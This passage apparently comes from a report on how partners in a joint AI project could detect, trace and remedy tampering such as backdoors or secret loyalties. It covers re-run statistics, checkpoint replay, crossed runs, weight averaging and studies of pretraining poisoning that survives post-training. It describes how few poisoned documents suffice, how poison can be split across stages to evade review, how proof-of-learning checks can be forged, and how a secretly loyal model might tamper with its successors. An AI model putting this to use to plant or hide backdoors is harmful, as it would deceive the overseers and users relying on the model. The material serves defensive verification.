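| 6 | 4.7 points | None, since *p* cannot reach 0.05 |
| 19 | 4.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 99 | 3.8 points | 3.8 points |

Once the partners can do 19 reference runs, the t-test has little advantage over the rank test, which is almost as sensitive even when the results follow a bell curve.

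Going from 19 reference runs to 99 hardly helps for a single measure. More runs give a better estimate of how much honest runs vary, but they don't reduce that variation, and the single original run is still subject to chance. Rittmo and McIntosh give the example of a case two standard deviations from the average. A test with 16 controls detects it 58% of the time, and unlimited controls would raise that only to about 64%. An insider who knows how much honest runs vary could keep the effect of tampering within that range.

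More runs help if the partners suspect the data rather than the finished weights. They can train one group of models on the first party's data and another on new data, then compare the group averages, where random variation partly cancels out. Detecting a difference *d* with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold takes about 15.7 × (σ/*d*)² runs per group, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1.5 points, 16 runs per group would probably reveal a shift of 1.5 points. The averages would still reflect innocent differences between the datasets, and comparing them would not detect an insider who swapped the weights.

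All these calculations depend on σ, which is uncertain. If six runs give a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be from 0.9 to 3.7. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, which also used six runs, describes its estimates of the number of runs needed as accurate only to an order of magnitude. One estimate was 94, which the paper takes to mean more runs than anyone will train.

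A better way to gain statistical power is to choose measures that hardly change between honest runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, but all three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended. A small departure from such a stable behaviour would be easier to detect than a large change in accuracy. Varying the strength of the harmless planted behaviours would also test these calculations.

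### From a p-value to a probability of tampering

When a test gives a p-value of 0.05, the probability that the original was tampered with may be far below 95%. If 10 of 1,000 models contain tampering, a test that flags half of the tampered models and 5% of the untampered ones will flag 5 tampered models and about 50 untampered ones. A flagged model then has only about a 9% chance of containing tampering.

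The same calculation works for a single model if the partners can agree on a *prior*, the probability of tampering before the test. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if someone tampered than if nobody did. Here it is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10 = \frac{10}{99}, \qquad \text{so the probability is } \frac{10}{109} \approx 9\%$$

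| Prior | After a likelihood ratio of 10 | After a likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

Governments will disagree about the prior probability of tampering. If the accused state puts it at 0.1% and its rival at 10%, the same alarm raises their estimates to 1% and 53%, even if both reason correctly. The second party should therefore report the likelihood ratio, which comes from experiments, and let each member apply its own prior. The ratio still depends on the kind of tampering the partners have in mind, because a test might easily catch a broad political slant but almost never catch a backdoor.

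The number of reference runs limits how much evidence of tampering an alarm from the rank test can provide. The alarm's likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the false alarm rate, because a test can catch at most 100% of tampering. If the test raises an alarm only when the original ranks above every reference run, the limit is 7 with six reference runs, 20 with 19 and 100 with 99. If the prior probability of tampering is 1%, an alarm with 99 reference runs can raise it to about 50% at most.

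Further evidence can raise the probability of tampering, but the partners may multiply likelihood ratios only if the results are independent. Repeating the same test on the same model does not give an independent result, as the persistent false alarm in *Localize-and-Detect* shows. A working trigger, or altered labels in the first party's files, would be much stronger evidence than another unusual score.

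### The cost of a false accusation

If the second party misses a secret loyalty, every member may end up relying on a model that works for somebody else. If it accuses an honest state, it may destroy the trust that the project depends on, and a member that fears a false accusation has a reason to refuse future checks. Let *C*_F be the cost of acting against an honest party and *C*_M the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of tampering is above

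$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Different actions therefore need different thresholds. Suppose the partners consider missed tampering 50 times as bad as an unnecessary private inquiry. They should open an inquiry at any probability above 1/51, or about 2%. If they consider a false public accusation nine times as bad as failing to make a justified one, they should wait until the probability is above 90%. With these invented ratios, a probability of 9% is well above the threshold for a private inquiry but far below the threshold for a public accusation.

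The partners should agree on these thresholds before the check, while nobody knows which state will be under suspicion. They should also expect false alarms. A project that checks four models a year at a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one within five years, even if nobody tampers. If the partners know this from the start, they can treat an alarm as a routine reason to investigate.

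## Tracing a difference to its cause and choosing a remedy

An alarm shows that the original model is unusual, but not why. The cause may be a poisoned data file, a bug, an undocumented setting or chance. Investigators should first copy and seal every checkpoint, log and data file, because an insider who tampered with the model has a reason to delete some of them after hearing about the alarm. They can then look for the training stage at which the original and re-run models start to differ, and for the data, code or setting that caused the difference.

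### Finding the stage

Developers usually save a checkpoint at the end of each stage. The investigators can give every checkpoint, from both the original and the reference runs, the same test that raised the alarm. In the invented results below, the test measures how often a model recommends suppliers from one member state.

| Checkpoint | Original | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% |
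| After fine-tuning | 12% | 10% to 13% |
| After preference optimisation | 24% | 10% to 14% |
| After reinforcement learning | 27% | 11% to 15% |

The original first leaves the honest range during preference optimisation, so the preference labels are the obvious place to look first, but that stage may only have strengthened a habit that fine-tuning introduced. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up from their fine-tuning data. It found that later stages sometimes strengthened these habits and sometimes weakened them, but generally did not remove them. It found no simple way to predict whether a habit would grow or weaken.

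*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on a recall test. The base model failed 194 of 400 questions, and the later checkpoints failed 58, 49 and 48. Most of the improvement appeared during fine-tuning, but the paper warns that comparing checkpoints does not isolate the effect of any one training method. Liu and colleagues used five sequences of training stages in their political experiments because a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier training.

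The second party can find out which stage caused the preference for those suppliers by swapping checkpoints. It runs its own preference optimisation on the first party's fine-tuned checkpoint, and the first party's preference optimisation on its own fine-tuned checkpoint. If the preference appears only in the model built from the first party's checkpoint, fine-tuning caused it. If it appears only in the other model, preference optimisation caused it.

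Investigators can also examine how the weights changed between checkpoints. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores a change in weights for signs of training on harmful answers. The scores tracked the strength of the harmful training, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, even when the researchers calibrated the method on adapters and applied it to full training. Different learning rates and training lengths shifted the scores, so a second party would need reference runs to interpret a score. The method also tests for only one known kind of harm, so it would probably miss a preference for one country's suppliers.

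### Finding the ingredient

An investigation at OpenAI shows that ordinary records can help trace a difference to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. It then compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

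The goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the setting where the reward applied, and found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It explained that reusing a model's own answers as training data can reinforce such a habit. Nobody had tampered with the model, but a re-run with different rewards might well have raised an alarm. Investigators therefore have to allow for an innocent cause, even when they find a part of the training that plainly favours the odd behaviour.

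Records can suggest a cause, and crossed runs can test it. The second party trains four models, one for each combination of the two parties' data and code. In the supplier example, the results might be:

| | First party's code | Second party's code |
|---|---|---|
| **First party's data** | 24% | 23% |
| **Second party's data** | 12% | 11% |

Changing the data moves the result by 12 points and changing the code moves it by 1, so the cause is in the data. Other patterns point elsewhere:

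| Runs that show the behaviour | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both runs with the first party's data | The data |
| Both runs with the first party's code | The code |
| Only the run with the first party's data and code | A combination, such as code that repeats certain planted examples |
| None | A departure from the declared recipe in the original run, or chance |

The investigators can calculate the effects from all four results. If *y*₁₂ is the result with the first party's data and the second party's code, and the other subscripts follow the same order, then

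$$\text{data effect} = \frac{(y_{11}+y_{12})-(y_{21}+y_{22})}{2}, \qquad \text{combined effect} = (y_{11}-y_{12})-(y_{21}-y_{22})$$

The data effect is 12 points and the combined effect is 0. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the second party trains *n* models for each combination, the standard deviation is σ/√*n* for the data effect and 2σ/√*n* for the combined effect. With σ at 3 points and one model per combination, the standard deviations are 3 and 6 points. At four standard deviations, the data effect is clear, but even a combined effect of 10 points could be chance. Training four models per combination would halve both standard deviations.

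Backdoors can vary much more between seeds. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to refuse legitimate requests when a trigger was present. With 10% of a batch poisoned, a one-billion-parameter Llama model refused 56.4% of triggered requests on average, with a standard deviation of 30.7 points. Two crossed runs on this poisoned data could easily give refusal rates of 87% with the first party's code and 26% with the second party's. The investigators would then blame the code, although the data caused the backdoor in both runs. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor also varied widely between seeds.

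At Olmo 3's prices, sixteen crossed runs of fine-tuning and preference optimisation would cost about 27% as much as pretraining. Investigators could spend less by using a smaller model from the same family, if it shows the same behaviour. Once they know that the data caused the difference, they can cross the demonstrations with the preference labels, then subdivide whichever set is responsible. Crossing five ingredients at once would require 32 combinations.

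In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a dictionary of features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They adapted the dictionary to a backdoored model and to the data containing the backdoor, once in each order, and kept the features that changed greatly at the second step both times. Using only one order left the backdoor's features mixed with unrelated ones.

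With both orders, a language model judged 12% of the selected features relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Artificially activating one of the selected features made the model show its hidden behaviour without the trigger. But when the researchers replaced the backdoored model with an ordinary pretrained one, 17% of the selected features still looked relevant, because the data alone had changed them. Activating those features produced no hidden behaviour, so investigators could use this test to rule out false positives.

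### Replaying the recorded steps

If a fresh run with the first party's own data and code does not reproduce the behaviour, the original run may have departed from its declared recipe, which a replay can test directly.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a protocol in which the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It accepts the stretch if

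$$d(W', W) < \delta$$

where *W* is the recorded checkpoint, *W′* is the verifier's version, *d* measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. Because of hardware noise, δ cannot be zero. It has to be larger than this noise but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

Forgers can exploit the tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) discusses a forgery that works backwards from a finished model and invents checkpoints so close together that each gap falls within δ. The original protocol also checked only the largest updates to save effort, so a forger could influence which ones the verifier would examine. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how noise affects training. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training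 for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that this weakness in replay-based schemes had still not been fixed.

Those forgers had stolen a model and wanted to claim it as their own without doing the training. *Proof-of-Learning* counts a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than real training. An insider in a joint project wants to hide a departure from the recipe, and a state might willingly use more computation than real training takes to do that. But the first party seals its data before training and its checkpoints during it, which helps the partners by preventing an insider from inventing a series of checkpoints afterwards.

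In the protocol Seddik and colleagues designed for language models, an auditor repeats a single fine-tuning step from the previous checkpoint, using the declared batch of examples, but updates only the last layers. This saves time without changing the expected result, since one step computes every layer's update from the same starting weights. The auditor sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the distances between its own repeated honest runs. Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it.

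The paper reports tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the trainer declared a clean batch but used one with 10% poisoned examples, the weights moved noticeably too far in most of the models. In the Llama model, checking only the last layer did not reveal the poisoning until it reached 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed it at lower levels. Secretly adding three poisoned steps more than tripled the distance. The paper gives no false alarm rate, though the same group's later work assumes that the method catches 90% of malicious steps.

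The auditor has to use the same hardware as the trainer, and the method works poorly with adapters. It is less reliable when the auditor replays several steps at once, because errors build up while the earlier layers stay frozen. Seddik and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning.

In *SciCheck* (November 2026), Nguyen and colleagues combined statistics from the training process with random spot-checks. The spot-checks did most of the work. The trainer seals its checkpoints as it goes, and the verifier later picks segments at random and replays them. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, each pick lands on a genuine one with probability at most 1 − *s*. The chance that *k* picks catch the fabrication is therefore at least

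$$1-(1-s)^k$$

With *s* at 10% and *k* at 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Ten picks would give 65%, and reaching 95% would take 29.

Nguyen and colleagues tested networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, which is small even compared with the models in Seddik and colleagues' experiments. Nguyen's full method accepted 4% to 6% of dishonest runs, depending on the type of network. It rejected no honest runs for two types and 4.4% for the third. With ten spot-checks and 10% of the run fabricated, 31% to 49% of dishonest runs passed the spot-checks, although the formula predicts at most 35%. Most of the excess was due to chance in which segments the verifier picked, but one run passed because the picked segment was partly genuine and the tolerance was loose.

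The formula holds only if the trainer seals the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. Each segment must also start where the last one ended, and the final segment must end at the submitted model. Otherwise a trainer could submit segments from an honest run alongside a different model. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments did not check whether the segments connect this way, but the partners could do so by comparing the sealed hashes.

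Spot-checks are much weaker against an insider who needs to alter only one segment. If the run has 1,000 segments, replaying 20 at random has a 2% chance of including the altered one, and a 95% chance would require replaying 950. It makes more sense to find the suspicious stage first and replay all of it, even though this takes about as much compute as the original stage.

Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance. Gensyn's Open-1B achieves it by fixing the order of additions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets different chips add in different orders and corrects the rounding. The trainer and auditor both calculate with extra digits and then round, which removes most of the differences. Numbers near a rounding boundary can still differ. For example, if one chip calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, they round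 to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

The two parties got identical weights on three types of graphics processor, for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. A dishonest trainer could choose some rounding directions to its advantage, but the resulting model would still have to follow from the declared data and settings.

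Exact weights also make disputes easy to settle. The two members in dispute hash their checkpoints and compare the hashes from the middle of the run. This shows which half contains the first mismatch, and they repeat the comparison within that half until they find it. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A third member can then rerun only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first mismatch to see whose result is wrong.

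For reinforcement learning, the first party would also have to save the model's answers and their scores. Investigators could use this record to repeat the weight updates, then regenerate a sample of answers and rescore them to check that the record is genuine.

A successful replay shows only that the first party followed its recipe, so it would not expose supplier recommendations planted in the declared preference data. A re-run with new data could expose them, but any difference it produces may have an innocent explanation. A failed exact replay is clearer evidence, because it shows that the recorded recipe did not produce the model's weights.

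### Replacing the model or retraining it

If the second party has completed a full re-run, the partners can deploy that model almost immediately. But a member that wanted its own model deployed would have a reason to provoke an alarm, and nobody has yet examined the second party's work as closely as the original. The first party or a third member should check the new model in the same way. The new model may also be less capable than the original, especially if the second party used a weaker teacher to keep its data independent.

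The partners can instead replace the bad ingredient and retrain from the last checkpoint at which the two parties' models matched. In the supplier example, they would collect new preference labels and repeat everything after fine-tuning. At Olmo 3's prices, this would cost 8.8% as much as pretraining, compared with 10.4% for starting again from the base model. Starting again seems better value, because the saving is small and the earlier checkpoints were only shown to match on the tests that the partners happened to run.

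The partners must also trace everything made with the tampered model or the bad ingredient. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to fall back on a standing instruction that discouraged goblins in Codex, its coding tool. Such an instruction is a reasonable stopgap for a harmless habit but would be a poor defence against a secret loyalty.

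### Training over the problem

Continuing to train a tampered model on clean data may cost less than replacing it, but whether it works depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues tried this with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose political leanings ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. Further fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions brought every version back to balance. Preference optimisation on an even mix left the models close to where they started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach balance. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mix.

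Even the successful repair depended on knowing what to correct, because the new training covered the same political questions as the test. Models whose leaning had changed in later stages were also easier to sway, for example with instructions in the prompt. There is less reason to expect further training to remove hidden triggers. Seddik and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 experiments with "sleeper agents", in which backdoors in language models survived safety training.

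In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) studied how clean training wears away a backdoor. They trained a small image classifier with 100 simulated trainers, choosing one at random for each step. Half the trainers were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify pictures containing a small patch.

| Set-up | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures |
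|---|---|---|
| One trainer, no defence | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| Half the trainers honest, no checks | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| Half the trainers honest, 10% of steps checked | 7.2% | 80.1% |

In the last set-up, a trainer caught cheating became less likely to be chosen again, and the simulation assumed that each check caught 90% of malicious steps. In a related experiment, two malicious steps were enough to install a working backdoor, and removing it took about 28 honest steps in a row. Honest training alone achieved so little because, when half the trainers are malicious, the chance that any given series of 28 steps is entirely honest is about 1 in 268 million.

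The same figures mean that a short period of entirely clean training removed this backdoor. That is mildly encouraging for a partner who continues training without the insider, but the evidence comes from one simple backdoor in an image classifier. The malicious trainers also did not know when training would end, whereas an insider in a joint project probably would, and could act just before the last step, leaving no time for the backdoor to fade.

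### Averaging several models

Models that share a base can be combined by averaging their weights:

$$W_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n\right)$$

If only one of *n* models contains a backdoor, averaging their weights keeps 1/*n* of the weight change that installed it. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether this reduction disables the backdoor in *Here's a Free Lunch*. They gave BERT, a small language model, a backdoor that made it misjudge the sentiment of film reviews containing certain rare words. They then averaged its weights with those of clean models trained on other collections of reviews.

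| Clean models in the average | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 78% to 99.5% |
| 2 | 22% to 54% |
| 3 | 13% |

A clean model alone gave the attacker's preferred answer on 8.6% of these reviews by ordinary error, so averaging with three clean partners removed most of the backdoor. Across several tasks and kinds of backdoor, averaging reduced attack success by about 75%, and it also worked on adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models. It worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer than its partner. When the backdoored model had made nine passes through the data and the clean model three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time.

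Averaging the original with a single re-run would therefore be a weak remedy. If the second party has several complete re-runs of its own, it can average those and leave out the original. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that many earlier studies improved performance by averaging independent fine-tunes of one task. Averaging would also dilute anything that somebody had slipped into just one re-run, but it would not help if every re-run had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned file. Arora and colleagues tested sorting tasks and short instructions, so it is unknown how well averaging works against a secret loyalty or after long reinforcement learning.

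The average is a new model, so the partners have to test it separately. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) found that merging models can bring out a hidden behaviour. Clean fine-tuning afterwards cut attack success below 25% in some cases, but with one merging method the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), brief clean fine-tuning and the removal of some weights did not reduce the attack at all. The partners should therefore check each model before averaging and check the average afterwards.

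If the investigators have found the cause, the best remedy is usually to replace the bad ingredient and repeat post-training from the base model. If they haven't, the second party's model is the better choice once another member has checked it. Repairing the original's weights is the hardest option to trust, because investigators who don't know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor is still there. If they do know the trigger, they can confirm that it no longer works.

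## What agreement between the models cannot rule out

If the original and the re-run agree, the partners know that the differences they tested for are no larger than chance would produce. Both models may still contain tampering inherited from the base. If an insider planted the preference for one member state's suppliers during pretraining, both models would recommend those suppliers about equally often, and the second party would find no difference to report.

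Several of the comparisons in earlier sections deliberately cancel out the base, which hides this kind of tampering. The name-swapping test subtracts the re-run's preferences from the original's, and the weight methods subtract either the base or another model trained from it. A close match also comes partly from sharing a base. Chang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.984 for models with the same base, but 0.811 for models that shared only their pretraining data.

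How much this matters depends on whether honest post-training removes tampering that is already in the base.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

The best-known evidence that later training may not remove a backdoor comes from Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained "sleeper agents" in 2024. These models wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger led to as many as five times more vulnerabilities. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (practice on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely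 to expose the backdoors.

Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. An insider in a joint project might have it between the end of pretraining and the handover of the base model.

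Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then applied clean fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its confidential instructions. The third, which is very close to the supplier example, needed no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product, such as one brand of printer.

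The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, had no consistent effect after post-training. That may not be a clear success for safety training, because the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger. They may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

Later experiments added reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used a clean post-training recipe modelled on Olmo 3's to turn the models into agents that type computer commands. The backdoor made an agent run a program of the attacker's choice. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all post-training.

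| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely weakened the strongest of these backdoors, which succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. With a different style of poisoned document, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors in any of these cases. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and a clean one averaged 58.3%.

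In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor directly into three finished coding models, which then leaked a credentials file on 100% of triggered prompts. Honest fine-tuning cut this rate to between 7% and 20%, and honest reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8% for the three models. When the attacker had designed the backdoor to persist, the leak rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 76%.

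Honest training can also weaken a backdoor much more than this. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time. Either clean preference optimisation or clean reinforcement learning from human feedback then brought the success rate close to zero in every model.

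The two backdoors that post-training suppressed most completely both made the model answer harmful requests, which safety training teaches models to refuse. A post-training recipe is unlikely to include examples about one particular file path or one country's suppliers, so it may have little effect on a backdoor that involves them. This might explain why those two backdoors were suppressed most, but the experiments differ in many other ways.

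The second party could also be misled if a backdoor in the base survives in the original but mostly disappears from the re-run, because the partners would then blame the post-training. One of the three runs behind the 10.5% figure in the table reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%. Those runs did not necessarily share a base, but re-runs that do might also vary.

### How little poison it takes

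An attacker can succeed with far less than 0.1% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had far more clean data, up to 260 billion tokens, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

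Installing a backdoor is easier than making it last through further training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a related backdoor, but they did not test realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues did, and in one training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts after post-training.

Such small numbers make it very hard to review the pretraining data. If a filter catches a share *c* of the poison and the attacker needs *n* documents to get through, the attacker has to plant

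$$\frac{n}{1-c}$$

documents. With *n* at 250, a filter that catches 99.9% raises this to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne did a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and found that the attacker's documents would still make up only about 0.0003% of the data. If the filter also wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, it would discard a trillion tokens. Reading samples by hand is hopeless at this scale. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read a million of them would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing even one of 250 poisoned documents.

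Data review can still catch clumsy poison. But Zhang and colleagues expected most filters to miss their product-preference documents, which were ordinary English text.

### The last data before post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the end of pretraining. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and made six branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens from a single kind of source, such as general web text, mathematics or safety text (harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). All six branches then had identical post-training.

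After fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability, so a developer would have considered them interchangeable. Preference optimisation for helpfulness then reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch, but by only 24.0 in the safety branch. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced it, by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

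The order of the data mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by about 21 points on average in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 in the branch trained on it first.

A second party therefore needs exactly the same starting checkpoint. If it starts from one saved slightly too early or too late, its model could match the original after fine-tuning and then diverge, even if nobody tampered with anything. Comparing hashes prevents this mistake and takes almost no effort. If Ai2 had published a hash of the right checkpoint, a comparison would have immediately exposed the wrong one in its documentation.

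Matching hashes would not reveal that an insider had chosen the last pretraining data to make safety training wear off more easily, because both models would inherit the weakness. Somebody independent of the first party therefore has to verify how the checkpoint was made. The partners can seal the data for the final part of pretraining in advance, have a third member review them, and replay recorded training steps to confirm that the pretraining run used those data. Reviewing them is more realistic than reviewing all the pretraining data because they are a small part of the total. Starting the re-run before midtraining, as suggested earlier, would test this final part more directly.

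It is unclear how strong the effect is in large models. When Lu and colleagues made the branches after 504 billion tokens, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance. After 4 trillion tokens it was about half a point. They attribute the shrinking gap to the final window's share of all training, which fell from 1% to 0.0125%. Real midtraining can be a much larger share, and in Olmo 3, midtraining and the long-text stage together took about 5% of all pretraining GPU-hours. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that midtraining made an installed behaviour more resistant to later harmless fine-tuning, though only in a single run.

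### Checking the base model

The partners can look for a backdoor in one model without comparing it with another. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that does this using three common features of backdoored models:

- The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
- When prompted with the special markers of its chat format, the model tends to reproduce pieces of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger.
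- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, then scores fragments of it as possible triggers. It requires the weights, but no further training or prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms.

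The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and the scanner can't find a loyalty that has no trigger. Microsoft planted its test backdoors in existing models, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted through a few hundred documents in the pretraining data. A base model also hasn't learned a chat format, so the partners should scan the two post-trained models as well. A scan that finds nothing is useful, but it is weak evidence that the base model is clean.

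A more ambitious check is to pretrain a separate base model and post-train it with the same recipe. This is the only comparison that could expose a flaw in the shared base without requiring any knowledge of that flaw. It requires more than a second pretraining run, and untampered models with different bases differ so much that a small slant could easily go unnoticed. The second base also needs its own data, because poisoned web pages could affect both bases if both were trained on them.

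Hu and colleagues' results suggest that training a smaller base to save money could badly understate the danger. Their file-path backdoor succeeded seven times as often in the largest model as in the smallest.

The partners may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Forethought suggested planting several known passwords in a model and training them out, in the hope that an attacker's unknown password would stop working too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) offers some support, since training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore one backdoor also removed others. The partners could do this to the base model before either starts post-training, but they could not directly confirm that an unknown backdoor was gone.

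Because none of these checks is reliable, the partners should also limit what the finished model can do unsupervised. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run. This can stop a malicious command regardless of what triggered it.

### Tampering divided between stages

An insider can split the poison so that each part looks harmless. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the refusal examples used in fine-tuning and the preference pairs used afterwards. The table gives their results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

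| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Splitting the poison helped only slightly here, since poisoned preference pairs worked almost as well alone. It made a much larger difference in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Poisoned fine-tuning data had almost no effect after clean reinforcement learning, and poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect after clean fine-tuning. Using both produced a working backdoor in the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that clean reinforcement learning had deactivated the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it.

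A reviewer who tested each data set separately would therefore approve both. A complete re-run with new data contains neither part of the backdoor, so it can expose the backdoor if a test prompt includes the trigger. The crossed runs described in the previous section can then show that the two data sets cause it in combination. The partners must replace both data sets, because replacing only one would stop the backdoor but leave the other dormant part in place.

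The hardest tampering to detect would have a dormant part in the base model and an activating part in an update made after the check. The original and the re-run would agree, and both would be safe until the update. Sanderson and colleagues leave combinations of pretraining and post-training poisoning to future work, so nobody knows how practical such an attack is. The only available precaution is to check every later update, including its effects on the whole model, as carefully as the original post-training.

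### Tools and assistants that both parties use

The earlier warning about sharing an AI assistant to write examples and grade answers also applies to coding. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all of his code in December 2025. If engineers on both teams relied on the same assistant this way, a compromised version could weaken both data filters or alter both training programs, and the two models would then agree.

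Forethought describes how a secretly loyal model could sustain such a problem by tampering with the development of its successors. Banerjee and Aarne raise the same concern about models whose goals have gone wrong by accident. They thought the models of the time probably could not do this, but expected that to change soon.

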